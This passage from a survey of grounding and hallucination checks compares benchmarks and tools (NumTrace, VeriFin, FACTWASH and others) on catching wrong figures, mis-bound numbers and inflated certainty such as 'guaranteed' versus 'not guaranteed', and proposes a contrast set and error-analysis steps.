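2. Add the prices: 2 × 80 + 120 = 280.
3. Calculate the discount: 15% of 280 is 42.
4. Subtract it: 280 − 42 = 238.

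The claim is correct, but MiniCheck rejected it. It also rejected a boiling point of 100C when the source gave 212F. Both cases suggest that it rejects correct claims when the source doesn't state the result. The benchmark results can't confirm this, because Ivry and Nahum don't report the two error rates separately or give the number of claims in each category. If there were 100 claims on prices, half of them unsupported, a score of 46% would be within sampling error of 50%.

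Ivry and Nahum trained their own checker, Paladin-mini, on 23,000 examples, including synthetic ones with errors in prices and dates. It has 3.8 billion parameters, about half as many as MiniCheck, and scored 96% on prices and arithmetic. Targeted training can evidently teach a small model to catch such errors. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the researchers' company, Qualifire, sells such checks, and the same team built both the benchmark and the training data, which may resemble each other.

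Targeted examples also didn't help everywhere. Paladin-mini was trained on date errors but scored 82% on times and dates, eight points below MiniCheck. On eight of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, Paladin-mini averaged 73.1%, compared with 77.7% for MiniCheck. A developer whose documents contain many prices might still prefer Paladin-mini, but only after testing both models on those documents.

### Recalculating figures, and near misses

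A pipeline can hand arithmetic to a program instead of training a model to do it. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this for answers about company filings. The pipeline splits each answer into atomic claims and sorts them into six types. To check a calculated figure, such as a profit margin, it picks one of 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from the filing's tables and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding.

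On 200 claims with calculated figures, this pipeline caught every error, while a general-purpose checker that also splits text into atomic facts caught 57% of them. Guo and colleagues point out that the two systems differ in several ways, so recalculation doesn't explain the whole gap. Elsewhere, they report an F1 of 90.2% for the pipeline on calculated claims, so it may not catch every error in other samples.

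Recalculation needs the right inputs. In a four-week trial at a financial firm, analysts found 27 hallucinations that the pipeline had missed. More than half were calculated figures for which the retrieval step had not found the inputs.

Small errors remain difficult to catch. The pipeline caught about 90% of hallucinations across all types of claim, but only 71.4% of the 50 claims whose wrong values were within 5% of the truth. The 95% interval for the share it missed is roughly 18% to 42%. Most of the missed errors were percentages off by 0.3 points or less, or amounts of money off by up to 2%.

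The 0.5% allowance may cause some of these misses. If it is relative, the check accepts any figure from 62.1% to 62.7% when the true margin is 62.4%. A wrong margin of 62.6% would pass even though the pipeline had recalculated the correct one.

Guo and colleagues found that numerical thresholds could raise the share of near misses caught to 89%, but they increased the rate of false flags by 8.3 percentage points. If 10 of 1,000 claims were near misses and the other 990 were supported, the thresholds would catch about two more errors and wrongly flag about 82 more claims. That trade-off could be worthwhile when checking drug doses, but probably not when checking a market summary.

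Hedged wording accounted for 52% of the pipeline's existing false flags, and restated figures for another 31%. A company restates a figure when it corrects or reclassifies an earlier one, so the filings contain two values for the same item. Recording which version a claim refers to would help a check use the right value, but tightening the tolerance would not.

### The right number attached to the wrong thing

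*NumTrace* measures a kind of error that has nothing to do with the size of the difference. The benchmark has 540 questions about US company filings, and its scorer gives every number in an answer three verdicts:

- **Value:** do the digits match the cited source, or does the arithmetic follow from the inputs?
- **Binding:** does the number refer to what the claim describes?
- **Support:** does an authoritative, current source back both the number and its binding?

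One question was how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filing, so the value verdict is a pass. But 256 is the number of shares held by one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645, so the binding and support verdicts are both fails.

The researchers call this "right number, wrong account". They tested three agents and counted a claim as failing if it failed any of the three verdicts:

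| Agent | Claims scored | Failing claims | Right number, wrong account | Share of failing claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 110 | 90 | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 92 | 71 | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 345 | 233 | 67.5% |

These errors made up most of the failures but only 5% to 15% of all scored claims. They usually happened because the agents chose the wrong number, and rarely because they miscopied one. The number was for the wrong quantity in 64% of these errors, the wrong period in 13%, and the wrong entity or scope in 12%.

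A check that only looks for the number in the source would accept many of these claims. It would usually reject those that apply correct arithmetic to the wrong inputs, because the result usually won't appear in the filing. Excluding claims that failed only because a correctly calculated result differed from the reference answer leaves 51, 34 and 130 claims, or 37% to 46% of each agent's failing claims. Most of these are probably real figures under the wrong label.

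Some of these errors are also small enough to fall within a tolerance, like the S&P 500 closing value in the market data. Claude Opus 5.5 reported ExxonMobil's debt due within one year as $4,892 million, which covers only the long-term debt due in that time. The full figure, including bank loans, is $4,955 million, or 1.3% higher.

Comparing a claim with the correct value catches most binding errors but not all. In 37 cases, the agent gave the correct value but took it from the wrong place. For example, one answer correctly gave Apple's 2022 pay-deferral limit as 50% but cited the 2024 document, which has the same limit.

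The agents did worst on totals for groups of firms. They bound 42% to 48% of these numbers correctly, compared with 88% to 100% for a single firm's holding on the same form. The group results are imprecise because only nine groups were suitable for the test.

The scorer in *NumTrace* is itself a check, and it makes errors even though it has the reference answers. A financial analyst reviewed 360 of its verdicts. After weighting to represent all the claims, 4.9% of those it had passed on binding were wrong, and 19.8% of those it had failed were right. The scorer passed 90.6% of claims, so its error rates are:

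false acceptance rate = (0.906 × 0.049) ÷ 0.120 ≈ 37%

false rejection rate = (0.094 × 0.198) ÷ 0.880 ≈ 2%

The analyst judged 12.0% of claims wrong and 88.0% right. Because wrong claims are rare, a 4.9% error rate among accepted claims can occur alongside a false acceptance rate above a third. The 37% is a rough estimate because it depends on 21 wrongly passed claims in the sample and because the analyst had seen two language models' labels before deciding.

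### Checking against tagged facts and a formula

A check could prevent many binding errors by finding the right figure itself before looking at the claim. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, built such a check for answers about US company filings. It uses XBRL, a system of machine-readable tags that give each figure's quantity, period and unit. Here is how it handles a question about Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year:

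1. A language model reads the question and the filing and proposes a plan: add research and development to selling, general and administrative expenses, for 2025, in millions of dollars.
2. A program looks for tagged facts that match the plan. It finds 34,550 and 27,601.
3. The program then looks for an authority for the formula. This can be an operation stated in the question, a calculation relationship in the filing's own tags, a registry of standard financial formulas or a definition in the filing's text.
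4. A solver called Z3, which determines whether a set of equations and inequalities can all be true, compares the result with the answer.

If c is the answer being checked, the conditions are:

x₁ = 34,550

x₂ = 27,601

v = x₁ + x₂

|v − c| ≤ 0.5

The last line applies the half-unit rule, which here allows a difference of half a million dollars. An answer of 62,151 satisfies all four conditions, so the system accepts it. An answer of 57,467 fails because it is off by 4,684. That number is the total for 2024 and appears in the same table, so a check that only searched for the number would accept it. If the program can't find a fact or an authority for the formula, the system abstains.

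Here the solver only has to add two numbers and compare the total. Most of the protection against errors comes from steps 2 and 3, which set the inputs and the formula without using the answer. A mistake in those steps can still cause a wrong verdict. Hall and colleagues found correct answers for 2025 that the system had checked against facts for 2026.

The table compares the system with an LLM judge on the same answers. Some of the judge's counts are calculated from published percentages.

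| Answers by | Question set | Judge: wrong accepted | Judge: correct accepted | VeriFin: wrong accepted | VeriFin: correct accepted | VeriFin: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | XBRLFiling (600) | 87 | 166 | 0 | 304 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling (600) | 1 | 554 | 0 | 560 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench (67) | 9 | 57 | 0 | 34 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA (403) | 31 | about 370 | 0 | 282 | 80 |

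On Qwen3-30B's answers to XBRLFiling, VeriFin made fewer false rejections and fewer false acceptances than the judge. It accepted 138 more correct answers than the judge and none of the roughly 230 wrong ones, which puts the upper limit on its false acceptance rate there at about 1.3%. VeriFin also accepted no wrong answers from GPT-5.5 on the same questions, but that is very weak evidence because only three of that model's answers were wrong.

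Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the same calculation relationships that VeriFin reads, which helps explain why VeriFin almost never abstained on that dataset. But across the six models they tested, it abstained on 18% to 51% of FinanceBench questions and 20% to 38% of TAT-DQA questions. Often the filing contained the necessary values, but VeriFin couldn't connect them to the quantity in the question.

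On FinanceBench, the judge accepted 66 of GPT-5.5's 67 answers, so it filtered out almost nothing. VeriFin blocked every wrong answer but also withheld approval from many correct ones. The exact number is unclear because the published results are inconsistent about how many answers were wrong. The judge's results imply 10, while another checker's results on the same answers imply 18.

The judge also appears to be the same model that wrote the answers, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. The judge worked from retrieved passages, while VeriFin had tagged facts and a registry of formulas. Giving the judge the same facts and formulas would show how much of VeriFin's advantage comes from the data and how much from the solver.

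That data takes work to assemble. The registry has 59 entries for financial measures, 19 of them specific to FinanceBench, along with 17 arithmetic rules and 126 financial concepts. Few documents outside company reporting have such tags. The savings leaflet has none, but it is short enough for someone to record its figures by hand:

| Quantity | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed rate | 1.5% a year | None |
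| Illustrated rate | 4.2% a year | Includes bonuses that are not guaranteed |
| Surrender charge | 3% of the policy's value | Before year 5 |

A program could use this record to confirm that the two rates differ by 2.7 points. It could also reject "a guaranteed 4.2%" if an earlier step correctly recognized that the claim was about the guaranteed rate.

### Checking only what the model declares

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, takes a cheaper approach, in which the language model has to declare what each of its claims uses. The test case is a system that recommends credit cards. Along with its explanation, the model lists the evidence entries, names and numbers behind each claim and gives the claim's type. A program then applies four rules:

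1. Every cited evidence entry exists.
2. Every declared name is on a list of allowed names.
3. Every declared number exactly matches a number in the evidence.
4. The cited evidence is of the kind required for that type of claim. A comparison, for instance, has to cite an entry that records which card wins in a category.

The rules rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gupta warns that these are not hallucination rates, because a claim can be true and still break a rule. The third rule uses literal matching, so it rejects 2400.0 when the evidence has 2400.00.

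The rules can also miss errors. The program doesn't check numbers that the model uses in its explanation but leaves out of its declaration. The third rule also accepts a number from any entry in the evidence, so "a guaranteed 4.2%" would pass even if the claim cited the entry for the guaranteed rate and the 4.2% came from a different entry. Checking each number against the cited entry would catch this error, much as Hall and colleagues tie each input to one tagged fact.

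In a small comparison, three human raters read 25 claims, 15 of which the program had rejected under the first three rules, and judged whether each claim used only names and numbers from the evidence. The majority agreed with the program on 12 of 24 claims, no better than chance. All three raters accepted four claims that the program had rejected, mainly because of number formats.

Sending the rule violations back to the model for one revision raised the share of claims that passed from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Claude's average number of passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67. Almost all the remaining failures broke the fourth rule, so better number matching would have changed few verdicts at that stage.

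Rules that start by extracting numbers also miss quantitative claims that contain no digits. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, sort invented financial claims by how easy they are to detect. Pattern matching can find "USD 1.3 billion" by its currency code. "Growth of 11%" has no currency code, so a check has to compare it with the source. A statement that a company "maintained stable debt levels" contains no number to extract, so an entailment classifier or an LLM judge has to compare its meaning with the accounts.

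## Can a check tell "guaranteed" from "not guaranteed"?

A claim can give the right number for the right quantity but state it more firmly than the source does. This error is certainty inflation. For example, "The policy will earn the illustrated 4.2% a year" has the correct binding, but the leaflet presents 4.2% only as a projection.

Little is known about how often grounding checks miss the difference between "guaranteed" and "not guaranteed". The closest measurement comes from a single-author study of the notes that AI assistants store about conversations. Two LLM judges each missed at least half of the misleading notes, but the study included only 20 such notes.

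### Which wordings support which?

*Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) summarises how logicians explain "must" and "might". "It must be raining" means that it is raining in every situation that fits what we know, and "it might be raining" means that it is raining in at least one. Whatever happens in all of these situations also happens in at least one, so "must" supports "might", but not the other way round.

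Financial documents use a longer scale, from "guaranteed" through "will" and "expected" to "may". The table shows whether a source with the wording on the left supports the same statement with the wording at the top.

| Source | "guaranteed" | "will" | "expected" | "may" | "not guaranteed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guaranteed** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (contradiction) |
| **Will** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
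| **Expected** | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **May** | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Not guaranteed** | No (contradiction) | No | No | No | Yes |

A guarantee supports "will" only if we assume the provider keeps its promises. A forecast never supports "guaranteed", however confident, because a provider that predicts 4.2% hasn't promised to make up a shortfall. Even a mild hedge matters on this scale, so the rewriting study's rule that "arguably" is harmless would be unsafe here.

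"Not guaranteed" denies the strongest wording on the scale, which doesn't make it the weakest wording. "May" doesn't support "not guaranteed", because a guaranteed payment is also a possible one. Negation can also reverse the order of strength, so a rule that only ranks words by strength would get some negative sentences backwards. For example, "the provider cannot pay bonuses" supports "bonuses are not guaranteed", but not the other way round.

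### "May earn 1.5%"

The leaflet guarantees 1.5%, so "The policy may earn 1.5% a year" follows from it. But people usually choose the strongest word they can justify, so a customer who reads "may" will probably conclude that the policy could earn less, and might turn down a policy that suits them.

Language models can draw the same conclusion. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tested five models on the step from obligation to permission. In the standard logic of obligation, "You must take care of your health" supports "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected this inference because it interpreted "can choose" as meaning that the action was optional. Most of the models did poorly on this step, yet they tended to accept the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". A check that made the same mistake would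 reject "may earn 1.5%", even though strict logic supports it.

*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) adds a third label, "ambiguous", for summaries whose plausible readings lead to different verdicts, and recommends filtering them out before scoring. "May earn 1.5%" is ambiguous in this sense, because the leaflet supports it if "may" means "it is possible that" and contradicts it if "may" means "possibly but not certainly". Filtering the claim out would hide how a check treats it, so a separate label such as "understated" is more useful. A developer can then decide whether to rewrite these claims or let them through.

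Models sometimes understate a claim because it conflicts with their beliefs. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in whether the main claim agrees with those beliefs. All 22 models and training checkpoints they tested wrote faithful summaries less often when the claim conflicted with the beliefs. Some summaries hedged, changing "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges". A check that uses the table would accept many of these summaries, because the stronger statement implies the weaker one. It should still catch a worse failure the study found, in which the summary reverses the claim without noting the change.

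### Conditions, dates and attributions

Dropping a condition usually makes a claim stronger, as with the leaflet's surrender charge, and adding one usually makes it weaker. A source that promises no charge at any time therefore supports "There is no charge after year 5". Time limits work the same way, so a rate guaranteed for ten years doesn't support a claim that the rate is guaranteed for the life of the policy.

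Adding an attribution to a claim makes it a different claim, neither stronger nor weaker than the original. "An adviser said that the policy guarantees 4.2%" doesn't support "The policy guarantees 4.2%", because the adviser could be wrong. The second doesn't support the first either, because a policy's terms don't show what any adviser said. A check therefore has to treat the speaker as part of the claim.

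*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) breaks the assessment of certainty into six questions for an LLM judge. Four cover overstated certainty, such as a missing "may" or a hypothesis presented as a fact. Another is whether likelihoods match the source, which also covers understatement, and the last is whether the summary attributes claims to the same people or studies as the source. An evaluator could use these questions as labelling rules for policy documents, but would need to add one about time limits.

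### How US insurance rules define a guarantee

State insurance regulators in the United States work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's *Life Insurance Illustrations Model Regulation* is a template for state rules on the projections insurers show to life insurance buyers. It defines guaranteed elements as the premiums, benefits, values, credits or charges that are "guaranteed and determined at issue", meaning when the policy starts. Non-guaranteed elements are those "not guaranteed or not determined at issue".

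Under this definition, a benefit can be promised and still be non-guaranteed. Suppose an insurer promises to pay a bonus every year but sets the amount each December. The bonus is a non-guaranteed element because nobody knows its amount when the policy starts, yet many readers would accept the claim "The policy pays a guaranteed bonus". Labelling rules for an insurance test set need to specify which meaning of "guaranteed" applies.

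The regulation forbids sellers to "state or imply that the payment or amount of non-guaranteed elements is guaranteed". The word "imply" makes this stricter than a check that each statement is supported. An advertisement that prints "1.5%" and "4.2%" side by side without labels may contain no false statement but could suggest that both rates are equally firm. The regulation requires insurers to label each kind of figure clearly.

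Insurers must also explain that an illustration assumes the current non-guaranteed elements will continue unchanged for all the years shown, and that "this is not likely to occur". Such an illustration doesn't support "The policy is expected to earn 4.2% a year". It supports at most "may earn 4.2%". A source that gave 4.2% as a best forecast would support "expected".

It is also easy to choose the wrong figure from these documents. According to the NAIC's overview of the regulation, each guaranteed element has a non-guaranteed counterpart in the basic illustration. The regulation adds a middle case that uses the average of the guaranteed and illustrated interest rates, which is 2.85% for the leaflet's two rates. An illustration could therefore show three values for the same policy in the same year, only one of them guaranteed. The regulation would not apply to the invented leaflet, but its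 definitions would still help annotators label claims about it.

### How often do models inflate certainty?

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how language models change certainty when they rewrite a sentence. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. The researchers also count upward and downward shifts separately. This distinction matters for grounding because an upward shift can turn a supported claim into an unsupported one, while a downward shift usually produces an understatement.

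Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to estimate whether each rewrite was more or less certain than the original. The model compared the certainty of the two texts on a five-point scale, without being told which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and they counted the pair as a tie if the two answers favored different texts. They chose direct comparison because trained models that scored each text separately gave uniformly high scores and missed subtle differences.

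Five models then rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The first four columns of figures give the certainty distortion for each task, and the last two give the ratio of upward to downward shifts.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language | Up per down, science | Up per down, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
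| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

News style explains some of the distortion. Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases such as "Scientists have" and used stronger verbs such as "discovered". But when people wrote news versions of the same findings, the distortion rate was only 23.9%, although those writers had other goals and more context.

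Larger models also distorted certainty, in both directions. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 made 31.7% of the sentences more certain and 24.0% less certain. GPT-5.4 more often did the reverse, making 15.1% more certain and 31.0% less certain.

The total rates may be too high, because they include slight shifts and any differences the judge reported by mistake. If those mistakes are equally common in both directions, they raise the total but don't change which direction is more common. The evidence is therefore stronger for which direction is more common than for the total rates.

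Repeated paraphrasing made the inflation worse in radiology reports, where Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. If each round had independently inflated 20% of the remaining sentences, the total would have reached 67%, so some sentences seem less prone to inflation than others. Downward shifts in certainty stayed roughly constant. On the scientific sentences, most of the distortion came in the first round. Belem and colleagues suggest that radiology reports may give models more expressions of uncertainty to remove, since they contain 4.84 per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. A system that summarises a leaflet, stores the summary and later rewrites it for a customer should therefore check the final text against the leaflet rather than the previous version.

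On the scientific sentences, telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty helped a little. Distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. The share of paraphrased sentences that became more certain fell from 26.7% to 19.4%.

### What low agreement means for gold labels

Belem and colleagues compared their judge with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. Agreement among the people was low (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25). The judge's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's, but doing better than a typical individual is a low standard.

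With agreement this low, one person's label can't serve as a gold label. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, estimates how reliability improves when k people rate each pair. Treating alpha as the reliability of a single rating gives:

reliability of the average = kα ÷ (1 + (k − 1)α)

Three ratings per pair would raise the reliability from 0.25 to 0.50, and 12 would raise it to 0.80. But even a reliable average can hide real differences in how readers understand a word. If half of readers think "suggests" is strong and half think it is weak, the average describes neither group. Test builders should therefore publish the individual votes as well as the final label.

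The 0.25 figure comes from ordinary rewrites, many of which change certainty only slightly. People would probably agree much more often about "guaranteed" and "not guaranteed", especially if they had the NAIC's definitions. A test set could start with clear contrasts like this one and add closer ones, such as "will" and "expected", only if annotators can label them consistently.

### Word lists against LLM judges

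*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a tool that looks for lost qualifications in the notes AI assistants store. In one example, a user tells an assistant that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The assistant stores this as "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026", and a later step gives Alice access she should not have.

The tool matches each stored sentence to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it. It then uses word lists to check whether a negation, condition, hedge, attribution or date is missing from the stored sentence. Kwon predicted that the lists would work well for negations and conditions, which English expresses in a limited number of ways, but not for hedges and attributions, which can be worded in any number of ways.

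Other researchers had marked these expressions in a collection of 105,596 sentences. The next table shows how well the lists found them in documents Kwon had not used to build the lists.

| Type of expression | Share found | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Negations | 94% | 89% |
| Conditions | 67% | 61% |
| Hedges | 66% | 89% |
| Attributions | 49% | 91% |

The list for negations was nearly complete, as predicted. The prediction was less accurate for conditions, because many of the words that express them have other uses. For example, "if" can mean "whether", and "subject to" often means "liable to". This is a serious weakness for policy documents, where a dropped condition can change what a customer pays.

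Longer lists did little to help detect new phrasings of hedges and attributions. Kwon wrote a set of unusual phrasings and added forty terms to catch them, which raised the share found from 25% to 92%. The longer list caught only 14% of a second set written afterwards. Three more rounds of additions raised that to 29%, a gain of two cases out of 14.

For the leaflet, a list would probably recognize the source's wording more reliably than the claim's. Regulated documents use a few standard labels, and "not guaranteed" contains an explicit negation. A model writing for a customer can express a guarantee in many ways, such as "locked in" or "you can't earn less than 4.2%". The tool would also have to detect that "not guaranteed" describes the bonuses in the leaflet and that the bonuses are part of the 4.2%.

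Kwon then added a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads one sentence at a time, reports whether the sentence contains a hedge or an attribution, and quotes the relevant words. The program discards any answer whose quotation is not in the sentence. On 200 sentences for each task, the model found 79% of the hedges and 60% of the attributions, while the word list found 62% and 45%. The share of detections that were correct stayed about the same.

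In the released tool, the model can only cancel or soften a flag, so it reduces false alarms but doesn't catch more errors. Kwon also tried letting it add flags. The tool then caught 93% of the misleading notes in a set written to defeat the word lists, but on notes from real use the model added three flags and all were wrong.

Kwon compared the word-list tool with LLM judges, which had to decide whether a note would mislead a later reader. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

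| Notes | Check | Misleading notes accepted | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Word lists | 1 of 20 | 7 of 24 |
| Real | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 of 20 | 0 of 24 |
| Real | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 24 |
| Adversarial | Word lists | 11 of 26 | 0 of 20 |
| Adversarial | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 20 |

On real notes, the word lists missed far fewer errors than the judges but raised more false alarms. On the adversarial notes, whose wording the lists didn't cover, Haiku did much better than the lists. The judges' explanations suggest that they accepted so many real notes because they checked whether the fact was still there, not how firmly the note stated it. They wrote, for example, that a note "accurately captures the core fact". Kwon acknowledges that a different prompt could do better, and asking the judges directly about hedges and attributions might help.

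These are pilot results. Haiku missed 14 of 20 errors, which gives a 95% interval of 48% to 85% for its miss rate. Kwon, the paper's only author, built the tool. In another part of the study, Kwon was the only person to label 101 notes made from business emails. When Kwon relabeled 40 of them without seeing the first labels, the new labels matched the old ones 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47.

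The label "misleading" also covers more than errors about certainty. Kwon sorted 20 misleading notes from conversations containing hearsay and found that 11 had lost a hedge, attribution, negation or limit on scope, while the other nine were wrong in other ways. If the judges saw these same 20 notes, the comparison is only partly about certainty. Among 29 misleading notes from business emails, only two had lost a qualification, so developers should find out how common the error is in their own documents before building a check for it.

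### Do models misunderstand "must" and "might"?

A judge could also accept an inflated claim because it misinterprets the wording, and tests from 2024 and 2025 found such problems. In 2024, Holliday and colleagues gave 29 models short arguments, and all of them made some basic mistakes with "if", "must" or "might". One invalid argument in the test goes from "A might be true and B might be true" to "A and B might both be true". For example, a policy might pay a bonus this year and might pay none, but it can't do both, so a summary that merges two possibilities can describe an impossible outcome.

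In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (February 2025), Wang and Shi tested the same arguments in three versions, with statements that were plain, certain or merely possible. OpenAI's o1 judged 100% of the plain and possible versions correctly, but only 77% of the certain ones. Llama 3 70B scored 75% on the plain versions, 84% on the possible ones and 55% on the certain ones. The models tended to answer "yes" to statements about possibility and "no" to statements about certainty.

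A check that rejects statements about certainty too often would reject "guaranteed 4.2%" correctly and "guaranteed 1.5%" wrongly. It would also accept vague "may" claims too easily. This tendency would not explain why a check accepts a false guarantee.

Ozeki and colleagues tested certainty more directly in October 2025. Their 480 problems included the invalid step from "there is a possibility" to "must". GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 94% of all 480 problems when given no examples. The judges in Kwon's test were newer, so they could probably distinguish possible from certain but gave the difference little weight. None of the three logic studies tested models from late 2026 or required models to find the relevant words in a long document.

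### Public benchmarks that come close

No public benchmark appears to isolate inflated certainty and measure how often a grounding check misses it or wrongly flags it. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) define an overclaim as a statement that exaggerates the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a scientific claim. They found no dedicated metric for overclaims, so they used an estimator that scores each sentence's certainty from 1 to 6. The estimator doesn't compare the sentence with a source, so its score can't show whether a firm claim is justified.

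Belem and colleagues have released their data, but their labels show which of two texts is more certain, not whether one supports the other. One of the nine error types in Bai and colleagues' synthetic test set is forecasts rewritten as facts. Results for that type alone would come closest to measuring whether a check can tell "guaranteed" from "not guaranteed", but they would not show whether it can handle numbers and certainty together.

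Insurance benchmarks show that the problem occurs in practice. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Design, Results and Industry Implications*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 14,430 questions about insurance in China. They call marketing copy the biggest safety and compliance risk, and the models scored between 46.83 and 83.18 out of 100 on its compliance. Typical errors included promising a "minimum interest rate guarantee" and payment "upon diagnosis" without mentioning exclusions. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many errors were false guarantees.

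That test measures how well models follow marketing rules, which is different from grounding. The leaflet guarantees 1.5%, so it would support a claim about a minimum rate even if a regulator banned the phrase from advertisements. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation.

Experts labeled its 1,020 questions and answers for breaches of Chinese financial rules, not for whether a source supports them. GPT-5.1 reached an F1 of 64% on the answers, compared with 47% for flagging every answer.

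### A contrast set for the leaflet

A test of this error has to vary the number and the certainty separately. Otherwise a check can succeed by learning that either 4.2% or "guaranteed" is usually wrong. The next table combines the leaflet's two rates with five degrees of certainty.

| Claim | With 1.5% | With 4.2% |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is guaranteed to earn … a year. | Supported | Unsupported |
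| The policy will earn at least … a year. | Supported | Unsupported |
| The policy is expected to earn … a year. | Understated | Unsupported |
| The policy may earn … a year. | Understated | Supported |
| A return of … a year is not guaranteed. | Unsupported | Supported |

Without the two understated claims, four claims are supported and four are unsupported. A check that only looks for the number in the leaflet accepts all eight and gets four right. A check that uses only the certainty must give the same verdict across each row, and one that uses only the number must give the same verdict down each column, so either can get at most five right. The verdicts on the two understated claims belong in a separate result.

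Adding "The policy is guaranteed to earn 2.5% a year" tests only the number, since 2.5% isn't in the leaflet. If a check rejects this claim but accepts "guaranteed to earn 4.2%", it is probably matching numbers without checking what the leaflet promises.

A few more pairs can cover dropped qualifications and guarantees that don't use the word:

| Supported | Unsupported | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
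| A 3% charge applies on surrender in year 3. | A 3% charge applies on surrender in any year. | Condition |
| The provider illustrates a rate of 4.2% a year. | The policy pays 4.2% a year. | Projection presented as fact |
| You can't earn less than 1.5% a year. | You can't earn less than 4.2% a year. | Guarantee in other words |

One leaflet is not enough to estimate an error rate. With 75 leaflets, the main table would give 300 unsupported claims. If a check accepted none of them, its false acceptance rate would probably be below about 1%, though the limit should be somewhat higher because claims about the same leaflet are related. The leaflets should also differ in which rate is larger and where the word "guaranteed" appears.

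## How does one find out why a check fails?

A check that accepts "The policy earns a guaranteed 4.2% a year" may have found 4.2% in the leaflet and looked no further, or it may have given no weight to the word "guaranteed". These causes need different fixes, and an error rate can't tell them apart. An error analysis can, in six steps:

1. Draw one random sample of false acceptances and another of false rejections, and mix in some claims that the check judged correctly.
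2. Have a reviewer label each claim from the source, without seeing the check's verdict or the original label.
3. Set aside the cases where the original label was wrong or the claim is ambiguous.
4. Give each remaining error one cause from a written list.
5. Report the count for each cause with an interval.
6. Change only the suspected feature and run the check again.

### Drawing the samples

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. The general model gpt-6-sol and the decision model pplx both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. But gpt-6-sol accepted 5.9% of the faulty responses and flagged 28.8% of the sound ones, while pplx accepted 31.5% and flagged 3.2%.

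These rates imply about 56 false acceptances and 499 false rejections for gpt-6-sol, and about 297 false acceptances and 55 false rejections for pplx. A random sample of 100 of gpt-6-sol's errors would include only about 10 false acceptances, too few to show why they happen. Sampling false acceptances and false rejections separately avoids this problem.

The sample includes correctly judged claims to keep the reviewer blind to the check's verdicts. A reviewer who knows that the check misjudged every claim can infer its verdict from their own label.

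### Is the label or the check wrong?

A reviewer who sees the check's reasoning may be persuaded by it. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, two adjudicators reviewed disputed summaries alongside the original label and two models' explanations. When both models had flagged a summary that the dataset labelled sound, the final decision agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both had accepted a summary labelled faulty, the final decision agreed with them in 27 of 40. Only the flags came with a quoted passage, which may have made them more persuasive. The flags may also have been right more often, but we can't tell without a group of adjudicators who saw no explanations.

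Some apparent errors come from how the labels are defined. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted a planted false claim. Judges flagged 209 answers that had not adopted the claim, and 176 of these either pointed out a conflict or declined to answer. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on what the check is for.

### Assigning and confirming a cause

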